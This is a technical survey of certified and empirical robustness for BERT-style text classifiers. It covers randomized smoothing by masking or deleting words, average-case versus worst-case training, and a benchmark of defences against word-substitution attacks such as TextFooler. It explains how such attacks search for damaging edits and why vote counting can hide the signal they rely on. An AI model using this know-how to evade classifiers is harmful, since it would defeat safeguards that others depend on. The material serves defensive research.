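RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) replaces most of the words in a text with the mask token that BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in during pretraining, so it needs no synonym table. The base classifier labels the text from the few words left visible. Zeng and colleagues adapted this from a method by Levine and Feizi (2020) that hides random parts of an input.

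The proof again depends on overlap. Suppose the attacker replaces r words with any words at all. If the random mask happens to cover all r of them, the masked text is exactly one that the original could have produced. When each word is masked with probability p, this happens with probability p^r, or very nearly so if the method masks a fixed share of the words instead. No label's share can then move by more than 1 − p^r, and the condition for a certificate becomes

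p_A − p_B > 2 (1 − p^r)

If 90% of the words are masked at random and an attacker replaces two words, both are masked in 81% of draws, so the attacker can change at most 19% of the votes.

This certificate uses Hamming distance, so a single inserted word is enough to void it.

### Deleting words

*CERT-ED* closes that gap by deleting each word independently with probability p_del. It then joins the remaining words in their original order and passes the result to the base classifier. Huang, Marchant and colleagues built it on a method that they and others had developed for detecting malicious software, which they extended from two labels to any number.

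Suppose an attacker changes "the film was good" to "the film was hardly good". With probability p_del, the random deletion removes "hardly", and what happens to the other four words is exactly what would have happened to the original. If x̄ is a text with one inserted word, then

p_del · p_c(x) ≤ p_c(x̄) ≤ p_del · p_c(x) + 1 − p_del

A similar argument covers a word the attacker removes, because random deletion also removes that word from the original with probability p_del. If the attacker replaces a word, the two texts match whenever random deletion removes the old word from the original and the new word from the attacked text.

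Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that, for a given number of edits, replacements weaken the guaranteed margin most. A bound for replacements is therefore enough for any mixture of the three operations. Solving the condition above for r gives the certified radius in edit distance:

r = ⌊ log_{p_del} ( (2 + p_B − p_A) / 2 ) ⌋

The radius r is the largest whole number for which p_del^r is at least (2 + p_B − p_A)/2. For a vote of 70 to 30 at a deletion rate of 90%, the threshold is 0.8. Since 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9³ = 0.729, the radius is two edits. If the attacker could insert and delete but not replace, the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + p_A − p_B), or 0.714, and the radius would be three edits.

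The method counts the attacker's edits and makes its own deletions in whole words, separated by spaces. RoBERTa's tokenizer runs afterwards, so a replacement that splits into more tokens than the original still counts as one edit. A misspelled word also counts as one replacement, whatever the typo. For a guarantee against single-character edits, the method can delete characters instead.

### How large the radius can get

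The deletion rate limits the certified radius. A unanimous vote has p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, so the formula reduces to the logarithm of 1/2 to base p_del. The table gives this maximum beside the median radii that Huang, Marchant and colleagues measured on short news items, film reviews and SpamAssassin emails.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
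| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 |

At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, the typical email reaches the ceiling. A radius of six at 90% requires a margin of about 0.94, so for at least half the emails the base classifier's votes were nearly unanimous even though it saw only a tenth of the words. Film reviews are far below the ceiling, and their median radius of two at 90% corresponds to a vote between 69 to 31 and 77 to 23. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective, which random deletion will usually remove, while signs of unreliable news tend to be spread throughout an article.

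High deletion rates leave few or no words in short texts. An AG News item averages about 38 words, so a rate of 95% leaves about two, and a rate of 99% usually leaves none. A higher rate raises the maximum radius that can be certified but gives the base classifier fewer words, and accuracy on unmodified text eventually falls as well.

These radii are hard to compare with RanMASK's because the two methods measure distance differently, so Huang, Marchant and colleagues count the texts that each certificate covers. On IMDB, both methods had a median radius of two at 90%, but *CERT-ED* covered about three times as many texts because it also allows insertions and deletions. On a dataset of satirical news with much longer articles, its certificates covered up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. RanMASK did better on AG News at 90%, with a median radius of four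 against three. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that masks help on short texts because they preserve the length and position of the words, and that in long texts the many masks may confuse the base classifier. Counting texts is a fair way to compare two proofs, but it exaggerates the practical difference, because nearly all the texts counted are the original with a few arbitrary words in it.

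### Setting the deletion rate by length

If a long article can lose 95% of its words and a short news item cannot, a single rate will suit one of them badly. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the rate depend on the number of words |x|:

ψ(x) = max( p_min, 1 − k/|x| )

Here p_min is the lowest rate allowed, and k is set so that a text of average length gets that rate. For IMDB with p_min = 90%, k is 23, so every review longer than average keeps about 23 words, while shorter reviews still lose 90% of theirs. A 460-word review has a rate of 95%. If that rate were fixed, the ceiling on the review's radius would rise from six to 13.

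The deletion rate rises slightly with the length of the text, which complicates the proof. When an attacker inserts a word, the smoothed classifier deletes words from the attacked text at a slightly higher rate than from the original. Even a shortened text that both versions can produce then has a different probability under each, so the simple formula no longer applies.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues handle this by assuming the least favourable base classifier that fits the observed vote, in which the winning label got its votes from the shortened texts that would contribute least to its share after the attack. Finding these texts is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves filling a container with items of different weight and value. The calculation is fast because the texts can be taken in order of the number of words kept. The result depends only on the vote shares, the lengths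 of the original and attacked texts, and the number of words those two texts have in common. The program can then test every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to one edit, then two, and so on, until a combination fails.

A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the number of kept words that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a chosen level. The table shows the mean certified radius on four datasets, counting misclassified texts as zero. LUN contains reliable and unreliable news, and Yelp contains reviews rated from one to five stars.

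| Dataset | RanMASK, 90% | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 5.09 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 4.83 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 50%, but it varies widely. AdaptDel's radii are 14% to 32% larger than *CERT-ED*'s. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius for spam and unreliable news but barely increases it on Yelp.

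Part of the doubling also comes from deleting more words. On SpamAssassin, the median AdaptDel+ certificate covers about 10⁷³ texts, compared with 10³⁹ for *CERT-ED* with a fixed deletion rate of 90%. But the earlier *CERT-ED* experiments reached 10⁶⁷ with a fixed rate of 95%, and with slightly higher accuracy on unmodified emails. Most of the 34-order-of-magnitude gain was therefore available without adapting to length. The adaptive rate is more clearly useful where lengths vary widely, because no single rate then suits both short and long texts.

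### From a sample of votes to a certificate

The formulas above use exact vote shares, which nobody can compute because a text of 231 words has 2²³¹ possible patterns of deletion. Each method instead estimates the shares from a sample. *CERT-ED* and AdaptDel use the same four steps.

1. Fine-tune the base classifier on randomly edited texts.
2. To classify a new text, draw 1,000 random edits of it, run the base classifier on each, and return the most common label.
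3. Draw 4,000 fresh edits and use them to compute a lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the runner-up's.
4. Put the two bounds into the formula in place of p_A and p_B. If the two samples disagree about the winner, report a radius of zero.

The first step matters because an ordinary model has never been trained on reviews with nine tenths of the words missing. Training minimizes

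min_θ E_(x,y)∼D E_{z∼φ(x)} [ L(f_θ(z), y) ]

This is the average-case objective, which has the same form as the adversarial training objective but takes an average over random edits instead of a maximum over permitted ones. Each training step draws a new random edit of each text, without searching for the worst one. With BERT, *SAFER* trained only the top layer this way and left the pretrained layers unchanged.

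The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the lowest true share that remains compatible with the sample at the chosen confidence. It is easy to compute when all n votes agree. A label with a true share of p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

One hundred unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.970, and four thousand give 0.9993.

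A certificate needs a lower bound on the winning label's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's, so each gets half of the 5% allowance for error. With 4,000 unanimous votes, the bounds are about 0.9991 and 0.0009, and the ceilings stay at 3, 6 and 13 edits. With 100 unanimous votes, the ceilings fall to 2, 5 and 12. Larger samples give tighter bounds, but each vote requires a forward pass. Drawing a separate sample to choose the two labels also avoids dividing the 5% among all the labels.

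The 95% is the minimum probability, over random samples, that the bounds for a given text are valid. If they are valid, every edit within the radius leaves the smoothed classifier's answer unchanged, so the 95% does not mean that 5% of those edits succeed. Over 10,000 texts, up to 500 could be expected to have an invalid bound, although the true number should be lower because the method is conservative.

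The certificate also applies to the exact vote over all random edits, while a working system estimates that vote from a new sample each time it classifies a text. The top two labels may be almost tied for an attacked text near the edge of the radius, so a vote of 100 or even 1,000 samples can pick the wrong one by chance. A developer who wants to rely on the stated radius needs enough samples to separate close results, or a rule for declining to answer when the vote is too close.

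### Noise on embeddings instead of words

Instead of randomly editing the text, a developer can add noise to the embeddings and use something like the Gaussian formula directly. The resulting radius is a distance between vectors, so it covers a replaced word only if the new word's vector lies within that distance of the old one. RSMI, a 2023 method from Moon and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to a model's internal vectors, and any radius derived from that noise must also be translated into word changes.

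Zhang and colleagues designed *Text-CRS* to certify a classifier's predictions against four operations: replacing words with synonyms, reordering, inserting and deleting. They pad each text to a fixed number of slots and describe every operation as a rearrangement of the slots combined with a change to the vectors in them. Deleting a word, for example, turns its vector into padding and moves it to the end. Each operation has its own kind of noise: a stepped distribution that favours close synonyms for replacement, random shuffling for reordering, Gaussian noise for insertion, and random blanking of vectors for deletion.

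Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on AG News, Amazon and IMDB, using an LSTM and BERT. They call their radii "practical", meaning each corresponds to an amount of change in words.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues dispute this for insertions and deletions. *Text-CRS* measures rearrangement by adding up how many places each slot moves. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 40-word text that fills all its slots, the other 39 words each move one place and the blank moves 39, for a total of 78. The shuffling noise can certify a total of at most 40, even when the vote is unanimous. For a text of n words that fills all its slots, the same deletion gives a total of 2(n − 1) and the limit is n, so the certificate cannot cover every one-word deletion when n is greater than two. Huang, Marchant and colleagues conclude that the certified edit distance is zero for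 any text longer than two words, so they left *Text-CRS* out of their experiments. The same four researchers repeat the criticism in *AdaptDel*.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is about the worst case. Deleting a word near the end moves few slots, and a short text with a lot of padding has a higher limit relative to its length, so *Text-CRS* may well certify many individual deletions. A guarantee in edit distance has to cover all of them, though, and *Text-CRS* does not. A second argument makes the case against the insertion certificate stronger. An inserted word can be any word in the vocabulary, and the embedding radii that Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors. The certificate therefore doesn't cover some words, wherever they are inserted. The 81.7% is best read as certified accuracy in *Text-CRS*'s own units, which can't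 be compared with a radius from *CERT-ED*.

### Edit distance and meaning

A certificate in edit distance is easy to interpret, but it only roughly matches what a defender cares about. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning. A paraphrase can take ten edits and still mean the same thing, yet fall outside most of the radii above. Any radius of one or more covers the removal of "not", a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

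The certified radii are also small compared with the changes that common attacks make. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed about 13 words in an IMDB review of average length. *CERT-ED*'s median radius for such reviews is two at a deletion rate of 90%. For AG News, the attack changed about nine words, and the median radius is three. The proof doesn't cover attacks of that size on a typical text, so experiments are needed to find out whether the smoothed classifier withstands them.

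## What an average over random edits says about the worst edit

The training objectives of randomized smoothing and adversarial training differ in one operation. Write A(θ) for the average-case objective and W(θ) for the worst-case objective:

A(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D E_{z∼φ(x)} [ L(f_θ(z), y) ]

W(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y)

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the same pair for images and trace training on random noise back to 1992.

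Suppose that φ only ever produces members of the perturbation set B(x). No random edit can then have a higher loss than the most damaging member, so the average over random edits cannot exceed the maximum. Averaging over the data keeps the order:

A(θ) ≤ W(θ)

A high average-case loss therefore proves that the worst-case loss is at least as high, but a low one proves very little. If φ gives every member of B(x) a probability of at least q, and the loss is never negative, then

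max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ≤ (1/q) E_{z∼φ(x)} [ L(f_θ(z), y) ]

For ten words with five choices each, a uniform draw picks any particular edit with probability q = 1/9,765,625. A classifier with two labels is right whenever its log loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. This inequality can therefore rule out all errors only if the average loss is below 0.00000007, which no sample of practical size could confirm.

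### Random edits outside the perturbation set

The ordering fails when the random edits go beyond those the attacker is allowed to make, as the edits used in smoothing usually do. Deleting 90% of a 40-word news item leaves about four words, an edit distance of about 36. If the attacker may make three edits, the chance that random deletion at this rate stays within that limit is less than one in 10³³.

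A(θ) and W(θ) then measure the model's loss on almost entirely different texts. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.05 on every version of a news item within three edits, and an average loss of 0.6 on four-word fragments of it. Its average-case loss is twelve times its worst-case loss. Another classifier could have a higher worst-case loss than average-case loss, so neither loss bounds the other.

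Smoothing for images also uses noise far larger than the changes it certifies. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 194. With this noise, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of their test images against changes of distance 1. They suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

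### A rare failure

Even when the random edits stay inside the perturbation set, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1,000 of the 9,765,625 variants of the ten-word text. Its average error over uniform random edits is about 0.01%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because an attacker needs only one of those 1,000 variants.

Random testing would probably miss the problem. The chance that 1,000 draws include at least one failure is

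1 − (1 − 1,000/9,765,625)^1,000 ≈ 0.097

or about 10%. A 95% chance of finding one would take about 29,000 draws.

Training on random edits has the same problem. If training draws one variant of this text per epoch, it will draw a failing one about once in 9,766 epochs. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on the failing variants and 0.1 on the others. The average loss is then 0.1003, so correcting every failure would lower it by only 0.0003.

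A failure that is rare under random edits may still be easy for an attacker to find. Suppose each word of a ten-word input can stay the same or change to one of four synonyms, and the classifier fails only when six particular words each change to one particular synonym. The other four words can take any of their five options, so 5⁴ = 625 variants fail, and a uniformly random edit causes a failure with probability 1/15,625. But if each harmful swap alone slightly lowers the classifier's confidence, a greedy attack can find the swaps one at a time. This takes about 50 forward passes, ten to rank the words by deleting each in turn and four at each position to try the synonyms.

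Image experiments by Robey and colleagues show how large the gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let both the random noise and the attack shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. A network trained on random noise correctly classified 91.15% of randomly perturbed images and 1.08% of attacked ones. A network with ordinary training scored 91.31% and 1.25%, so training on noise improved neither figure. Adversarial training with projected gradient ascent gave 84.15% and 47.07%. Training on random edits had also helped little in the exhaustive typo test by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues.

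### How the vote turns an average into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing also trains on an average over random edits, but its certificate covers every edit within a limit. This is consistent with the failures above, which occur in the base classifier, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.

Suppose the five choices at each position of the ten-word text are all synonyms of one another, and the random edit redraws every word from its five choices. An attacker submits one of the 1,000 variants that the base classifier gets wrong. The smoothed classifier redraws all ten words before running the base classifier, so the redrawn texts have the same distribution as they would for the original text. The correct label still gets 99.99% of the vote. The worst-case error is therefore 1 for the base classifier and 0 for the smoothed classifier, although both use the same weights.

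For most kinds of random edit, the copies of two neighbouring texts overlap only partly, so the vote can change a little. The overlap arguments for synonyms and masks both apply one general limit:

|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ d(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. The texts that the base classifier labels c form one such set, so the two probabilities of that set differ by at most d.

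*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines a smoothing guarantee in general terms. The guarantee combines a distance between two probability distributions with a rule for how large that distance can be, for a given vote, before the result might change. It must hold for every function that outputs 0 or 1.

Gaussian noise similarly limits how fast the vote can change. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the Gaussian certificate by showing that Φ⁻¹(p_c) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. With σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.5, a 90% share of the vote cannot fall below about 61%.

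These bounds all apply to p_c, an average over random edits, and not to a single output of f_θ. A developer who trains on random edits and then runs the model once on each incoming text therefore has no certificate. The training may have made the model more robust, but only attacks or exhaustive search can show that. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) similarly separates training from smoothing. It finds that training on noise narrows the range of functions the network can fit to its training data, while smoothing supplies the certificate even without such training.

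### From training loss to certified radius

Training lowers a log loss, while the certificate depends on a count of votes. Jensen's inequality connects the training loss to a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Let π_θ(z) be the probability that the base classifier gives to the correct label on the edited copy z. The function −log is convex, so

−log E_{z∼φ(x)} [ π_θ(z) ] ≤ E_{z∼φ(x)} [ −log π_θ(z) ]

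Training on random edits lowers the average log loss over edited copies of a text. This average is an upper bound on the log loss of the averaged classifier, which averages the predicted probabilities across copies. For example, if the base classifier gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two copies, the averaged probability is 0.5 and its log loss is 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20.

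*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) compares these two losses but calls the average loss a lower bound on the other. For log loss, it is an upper bound. The mistake may come from a change of sign. Cohen and colleagues use log-probabilities to justify training on noise, and these lack the minus sign in log loss, so the inequality is reversed.

A similar argument covers the vote itself. When the base classifier mislabels a copy, some other label has at least as much probability as the correct one, so π_θ(z) is at most 1/2 and the log loss is at least log 2. The share of mislabelled copies therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by log 2, and

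p_y(x) ≥ 1 − E_{z∼φ(x)} [ −log π_θ(z) ] / log 2

If the average log loss over random deletions of a text is 0.1, the correct label has at least 85.6% of the vote. At a deletion rate of 90%, that share certifies the vote's prediction against any four edits of any kind. An average loss of 0.1 is therefore enough for a worst-case guarantee on the vote, though it would guarantee almost nothing about the base classifier under attack.

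### When training on noise helps

Cohen and colleagues train on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, asked whether such training always lowers the smoothed classifier's error on unmodified inputs. They assumed two labels and a training process that finds the best possible classifier, and found that this depends on how far apart the regions of one class lie.

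In the simplest example, inputs are points on a number line. Label 1 covers two segments with a narrow gap between them, and label 0 covers everything else. The noise is so wide that most noisy copies of any point land on label 0. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over these copies, so it returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on both segments.

With training on noise, the base classifier learns to label the gap 1, because most of the noisy training points that land there came from one of the segments. This adds enough votes for 1 that the smoothed classifier now returns 1 across both segments and the gap, and is wrong only in the gap.

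Once the gap is wider than half the range of the training noise, the base classifier no longer fills it and the benefit disappears. For round regions that lie further apart than the noise can reach, Pal and Sulam prove that any training noise makes the error worse. Each region shrinks once when the base classifier is trained on noisy data and again when the smoothed classifier takes a majority vote.

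On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some training noise always helped. Pal and Sulam take this as a sign that in real data the regions of one class lie close together. The best amount of training noise was not necessarily the amount used in the vote. The text methods described earlier train and vote with the same kind of random edit, so a separate deletion rate for training might be worth trying. The evidence for this is indirect because the experiments used no text and did not measure certified accuracy.

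### Training on the worst of a few random edits

Several methods lie between the average and the maximum. One simple compromise draws m random edits and trains on whichever has the highest loss:

E_(x,y)∼D E_{z₁,…,z_m∼φ(x)} [ max_j L(f_θ(z_j), y) ]

With m = 1, this is the average-case objective. As m grows, it approaches the highest loss among the edits that φ can produce. If a model fails on 10% of edits, twenty draws include at least one failure 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. For the classifier that fails on 1,000 of 9,765,625 variants, twenty draws include a failure only 0.2% of the time.

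Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied a version of this idea to text. Their method, LEAF, fine-tunes the text encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. Instead of using labels, it keeps the embedding of an edited sentence close to the one that the original encoder gave the unedited sentence:

min_θ E_x [ max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} ‖ g₀(x) − g_θ(x′) ‖² ]

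where g₀ is the original encoder, g_θ is the one in training, and B(x) contains sentences within a small number of character edits. LEAF approximates the maximum in two steps:

1. Choose ρ random positions in the sentence, try a space at each, and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Try ρ random characters at that position, and keep the one with the highest loss.

With ρ = 1 there is only one candidate, so the result is a random edit. The number of candidates doesn't depend on sentence length, which makes it easy to attack a whole batch at once. LEAF also rejects edits that create a new English word, because these could change the meaning.

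Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoders on AG News, without training them on labelled news items, against a stronger attack that could change one character. Training with random edits alone (ρ = 1) raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, about half the 18.7-point gain from training with ρ = 50.

Random edits did much better here than in the typo experiment. The limits on the attacker may partly explain this. Allowing only one character edit keeps the perturbation set fairly small, so a random draw has a reasonable chance of finding a weak point, while the typo test allowed up to three changes per sentence. The models and objectives were also very different, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

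In a separate test on a smaller CLIP model, training with LEAF at ρ = 50 gave 59.8% accuracy under attack, close to the 60.2% from training with the full version of the stronger attack.

### Ignoring a small share of failures

Robey and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer chooses what share τ of random perturbations the model may get wrong. An input counts as a failure only if the model misclassifies more than that share:

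Pr_{z∼φ(x)} [ f_θ(z) ≠ y ] > τ

They call this probabilistic robustness. For training, they replace the count with a smoother quantity, the average loss over the fraction τ of perturbations with the highest loss. The algorithm draws random perturbations of each input, estimates the loss that only a fraction τ of them exceed, and trains the model to reduce the amount by which losses exceed this threshold.

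The table compares the objectives on the example, using a loss of 3.0 for each edit that fails and 0.1 for each of the rest. The middle column shows the results if 10% of edits fail, and the right-hand column shows them if 1,000 of 9,765,625 fail.

| Objective | 10% of edits fail | About 0.01% of edits fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random edits | 0.390 | 0.100 |
| Worst of 20 random edits | 2.65 | 0.106 |
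| Worst of 50 random edits | 2.99 | 0.115 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 3.00 | 0.130 |
| Worst edit | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Compromises between the average and the worst case are close to the worst case when failures are common and close to the average when failures are rare. An attacker who searches well can exploit rare failures as well as common ones.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The probabilistic method classified 93.77% of randomly perturbed images correctly. It was right on at least 99% of the random perturbations for 88.55% of the test images, while the best adversarial training method achieved this for 82.90% of them. The probabilistic method's accuracy under attack was 0.71%. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training with projected gradient ascent. Robey and colleagues ran all their experiments on images.

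Allowing a classifier to be wrong on a set fraction of random edits is meant to avoid the conservatism of adversarial training, and it suits a developer who worries about accidental noise. Against a deliberate attacker, this kind of robustness is much more useful when the classifier's output is decided by a majority vote over randomly edited copies of the text. If the base classifier is wrong on at most 10% of random deletions of a text, the correct label gets at least 90% of the vote. At a deletion rate of 90%, this guarantees that no attacker can change the result with four or fewer edits.

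Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also aim to raise the probability that a model withstands random perturbations. They train on adversarial examples but weight each one in proportion to exp(−c L), where L is its loss and c is a constant, to keep the model from concentrating too much on extreme cases. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 0.5 and 3.0 get weights of 0.92 and 0.08, whereas ordinary adversarial training would weight them equally.

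Their justification is a lower bound on this probability. They write it with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but when expanded it becomes

Pr_{z∼φ(x)} [ f_θ(z) = y ] ≥ 1 − E_{z∼φ(x)} [ L(f_θ(z), y) ] / ℓ

where ℓ is the lowest loss on any misclassified input. For log loss, ℓ is at least log 2, so the bound has the same form as the one on the vote above. Raising it means lowering the average-case loss. The weights correct for the fact that the method samples damaging examples more often than φ would, and with exact weights its gradient would equal the gradient of the average-case objective. In practice it estimates the weights from a small batch, so the two will differ somewhat. The name therefore suggests more protection against a worst-case attacker than the objective provides. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir developed the method for images and report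 that it consistently raises the probability of withstanding random perturbations.

### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

The other compromises train a single model to withstand edits. Salman and colleagues instead search for the input that does most damage to the smoothed classifier. In the notation above, their objective is

E_(x,y)∼D max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} ( −log E_{z∼φ(x′)} [ π_θ(z) ] )

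The attacker chooses x′ before the random noise is drawn, as would happen when a smoothed classifier is in use. B(x) contains the small changes the attacker may make, and φ then adds Gaussian noise.

The logarithm has to be taken after the probabilities are averaged. Suppose an attacker tests two possible changes, each with four noisy copies. The correct label has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 after the first change, and 0.4 on every copy after the second. If there are only two labels, the correct label wins the vote three to one after the first change and loses all four votes after the second.

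| Probabilities for the correct label | Log of the average | Average of the logs | Votes for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 0.39 | 2.38 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 4 |

Both logs are negated, so higher values mean more damage. An attack that maximizes the average of the logs would choose the change that leaves the vote intact, because one very bad copy dominates the average. Salman and colleagues note that attacks of this kind had worked poorly for Cohen and colleagues.

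The training procedure estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies and uses gradient steps to search for the worst point, x′. It then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the point it finds. The search may miss the worst point, so training alone proves nothing. The certificate still comes from the vote and uses the same formula, but the winning class now receives a larger share of the vote.

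At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, followed by a vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because that training does not prepare the model for the noise.

Salman and colleagues tested only images. A text version would have to search over words instead of following a gradient through pixels, and it would need several forward passes to estimate each candidate edit's effect on the vote. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* do not attempt this.

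## Accuracy under attack: the two methods compared

Neither training objective predicts how many texts a model will still classify correctly under attack, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment. Most researchers had tested their defences under limits they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. In 2021, Li, Xu and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences, including their own FreeLB++, against the same attacks.

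### The 2021 benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues applied each defence to a fine-tuned BERT and attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, using 1,000 test texts each from AG News and IMDB. They limited the share of words an attack could change and capped its queries at 50 per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review. They chose 50 candidates per word because a larger number hardly strengthened the attacks on undefended BERT.

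They also withheld the attacker's synonym list from the defender, so defences that needed a list had to build one from a different embedding space than the attacker's. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

The two smoothing methods, SAFER and RanMASK, averaged the base classifier's scores over 100 randomly altered copies of each news item and 16 of each review. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Augmentation" means adding the altered texts produced by an attack to the training data.

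| Defence | AG News, unmodified | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, unmodified | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| *SAFER* | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |

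FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets. Augmentation comes second on AG News, but the defender must know in advance which attack to train on. Excluding FreeLB++, the table shows no clear winner between adversarial training and smoothing. *SAFER* and ordinary FreeLB are level on AG News. On IMDB, *SAFER* is ten points ahead of FreeLB, and RanMASK is seven points behind FreeLB.

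The lead of FreeLB++ also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK kept 49.5% accuracy, ordinary FreeLB 43.9% and FreeLB++ 41.8%. The longer search through the embeddings in FreeLB++ therefore brought no benefit against this attack, which picks words that fit the sentence. Li, Xu and colleagues describe the lead of FreeLB++ on IMDB as large, but over *SAFER* it was 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts, sampling error alone can move each accuracy figure by about three points.

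FreeLB++ had a further advantage because the paper that proposed it also ran the comparison. It used 30 search steps on AG News, the number at which its accuracy under attack peaked, while the other defences largely kept the settings from their original papers. Removing the limit on the shift also helped projected gradient ascent, raising its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. The gain therefore seems to come from the larger search region and not from anything specific to FreeLB++.

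### Counting votes hides the attacker's signal

A smoothed classifier normally counts the labels that the base classifier returns for randomly altered copies of a text. Li, Xu and colleagues averaged the base classifier's scores instead, which changed accuracy by more than most of the differences between defences. The table shows accuracy on AG News under TextFooler for each way of combining the results, with RanMASK at two masking rates.

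| Defence | Averaged scores | Counted votes |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9 | 47.9 |

With counted votes, *SAFER* would have beaten FreeLB++ by 27 points. However, much of the improvement probably comes from the attack failing to detect which replacements help it. TextFooler keeps a replacement if it lowers the score of the correct label. Suppose a replacement raises the share of wrong votes from 0.1% to 0.5%. A sample of 100 copies will still be unanimous 61% of the time, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. The attack then detects no change and tries another word, although several such replacements together might have changed the label. Averaged scores can reveal the small loss of confidence.

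RanMASK with 5% masking supports this explanation. To certify a prediction against a single replaced word, it would need a vote margin above 2 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.9, but a margin cannot exceed 1, so it can never certify a prediction. With averaged scores, it is barely more robust than undefended BERT. With votes, it outperforms the 90% version by more than 20 points. Copies with 5% of the words masked are nearly identical and tend to agree, so the vote gives the attacker almost no information. At 90% masking, the copies disagree more often, and counting votes instead of averaging scores adds only ten points.

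Li, Xu and colleagues recommend averaged scores for research comparisons, because no effective attack on voting classifiers existed at the time. There is a case for testing the vote as well, because a developer would run it and the certificates described earlier apply to it, not to an average of unbounded scores. The 78.6% figure is correct for TextFooler against the voting version of *SAFER*, but an attacker who knows about the vote may do much better.

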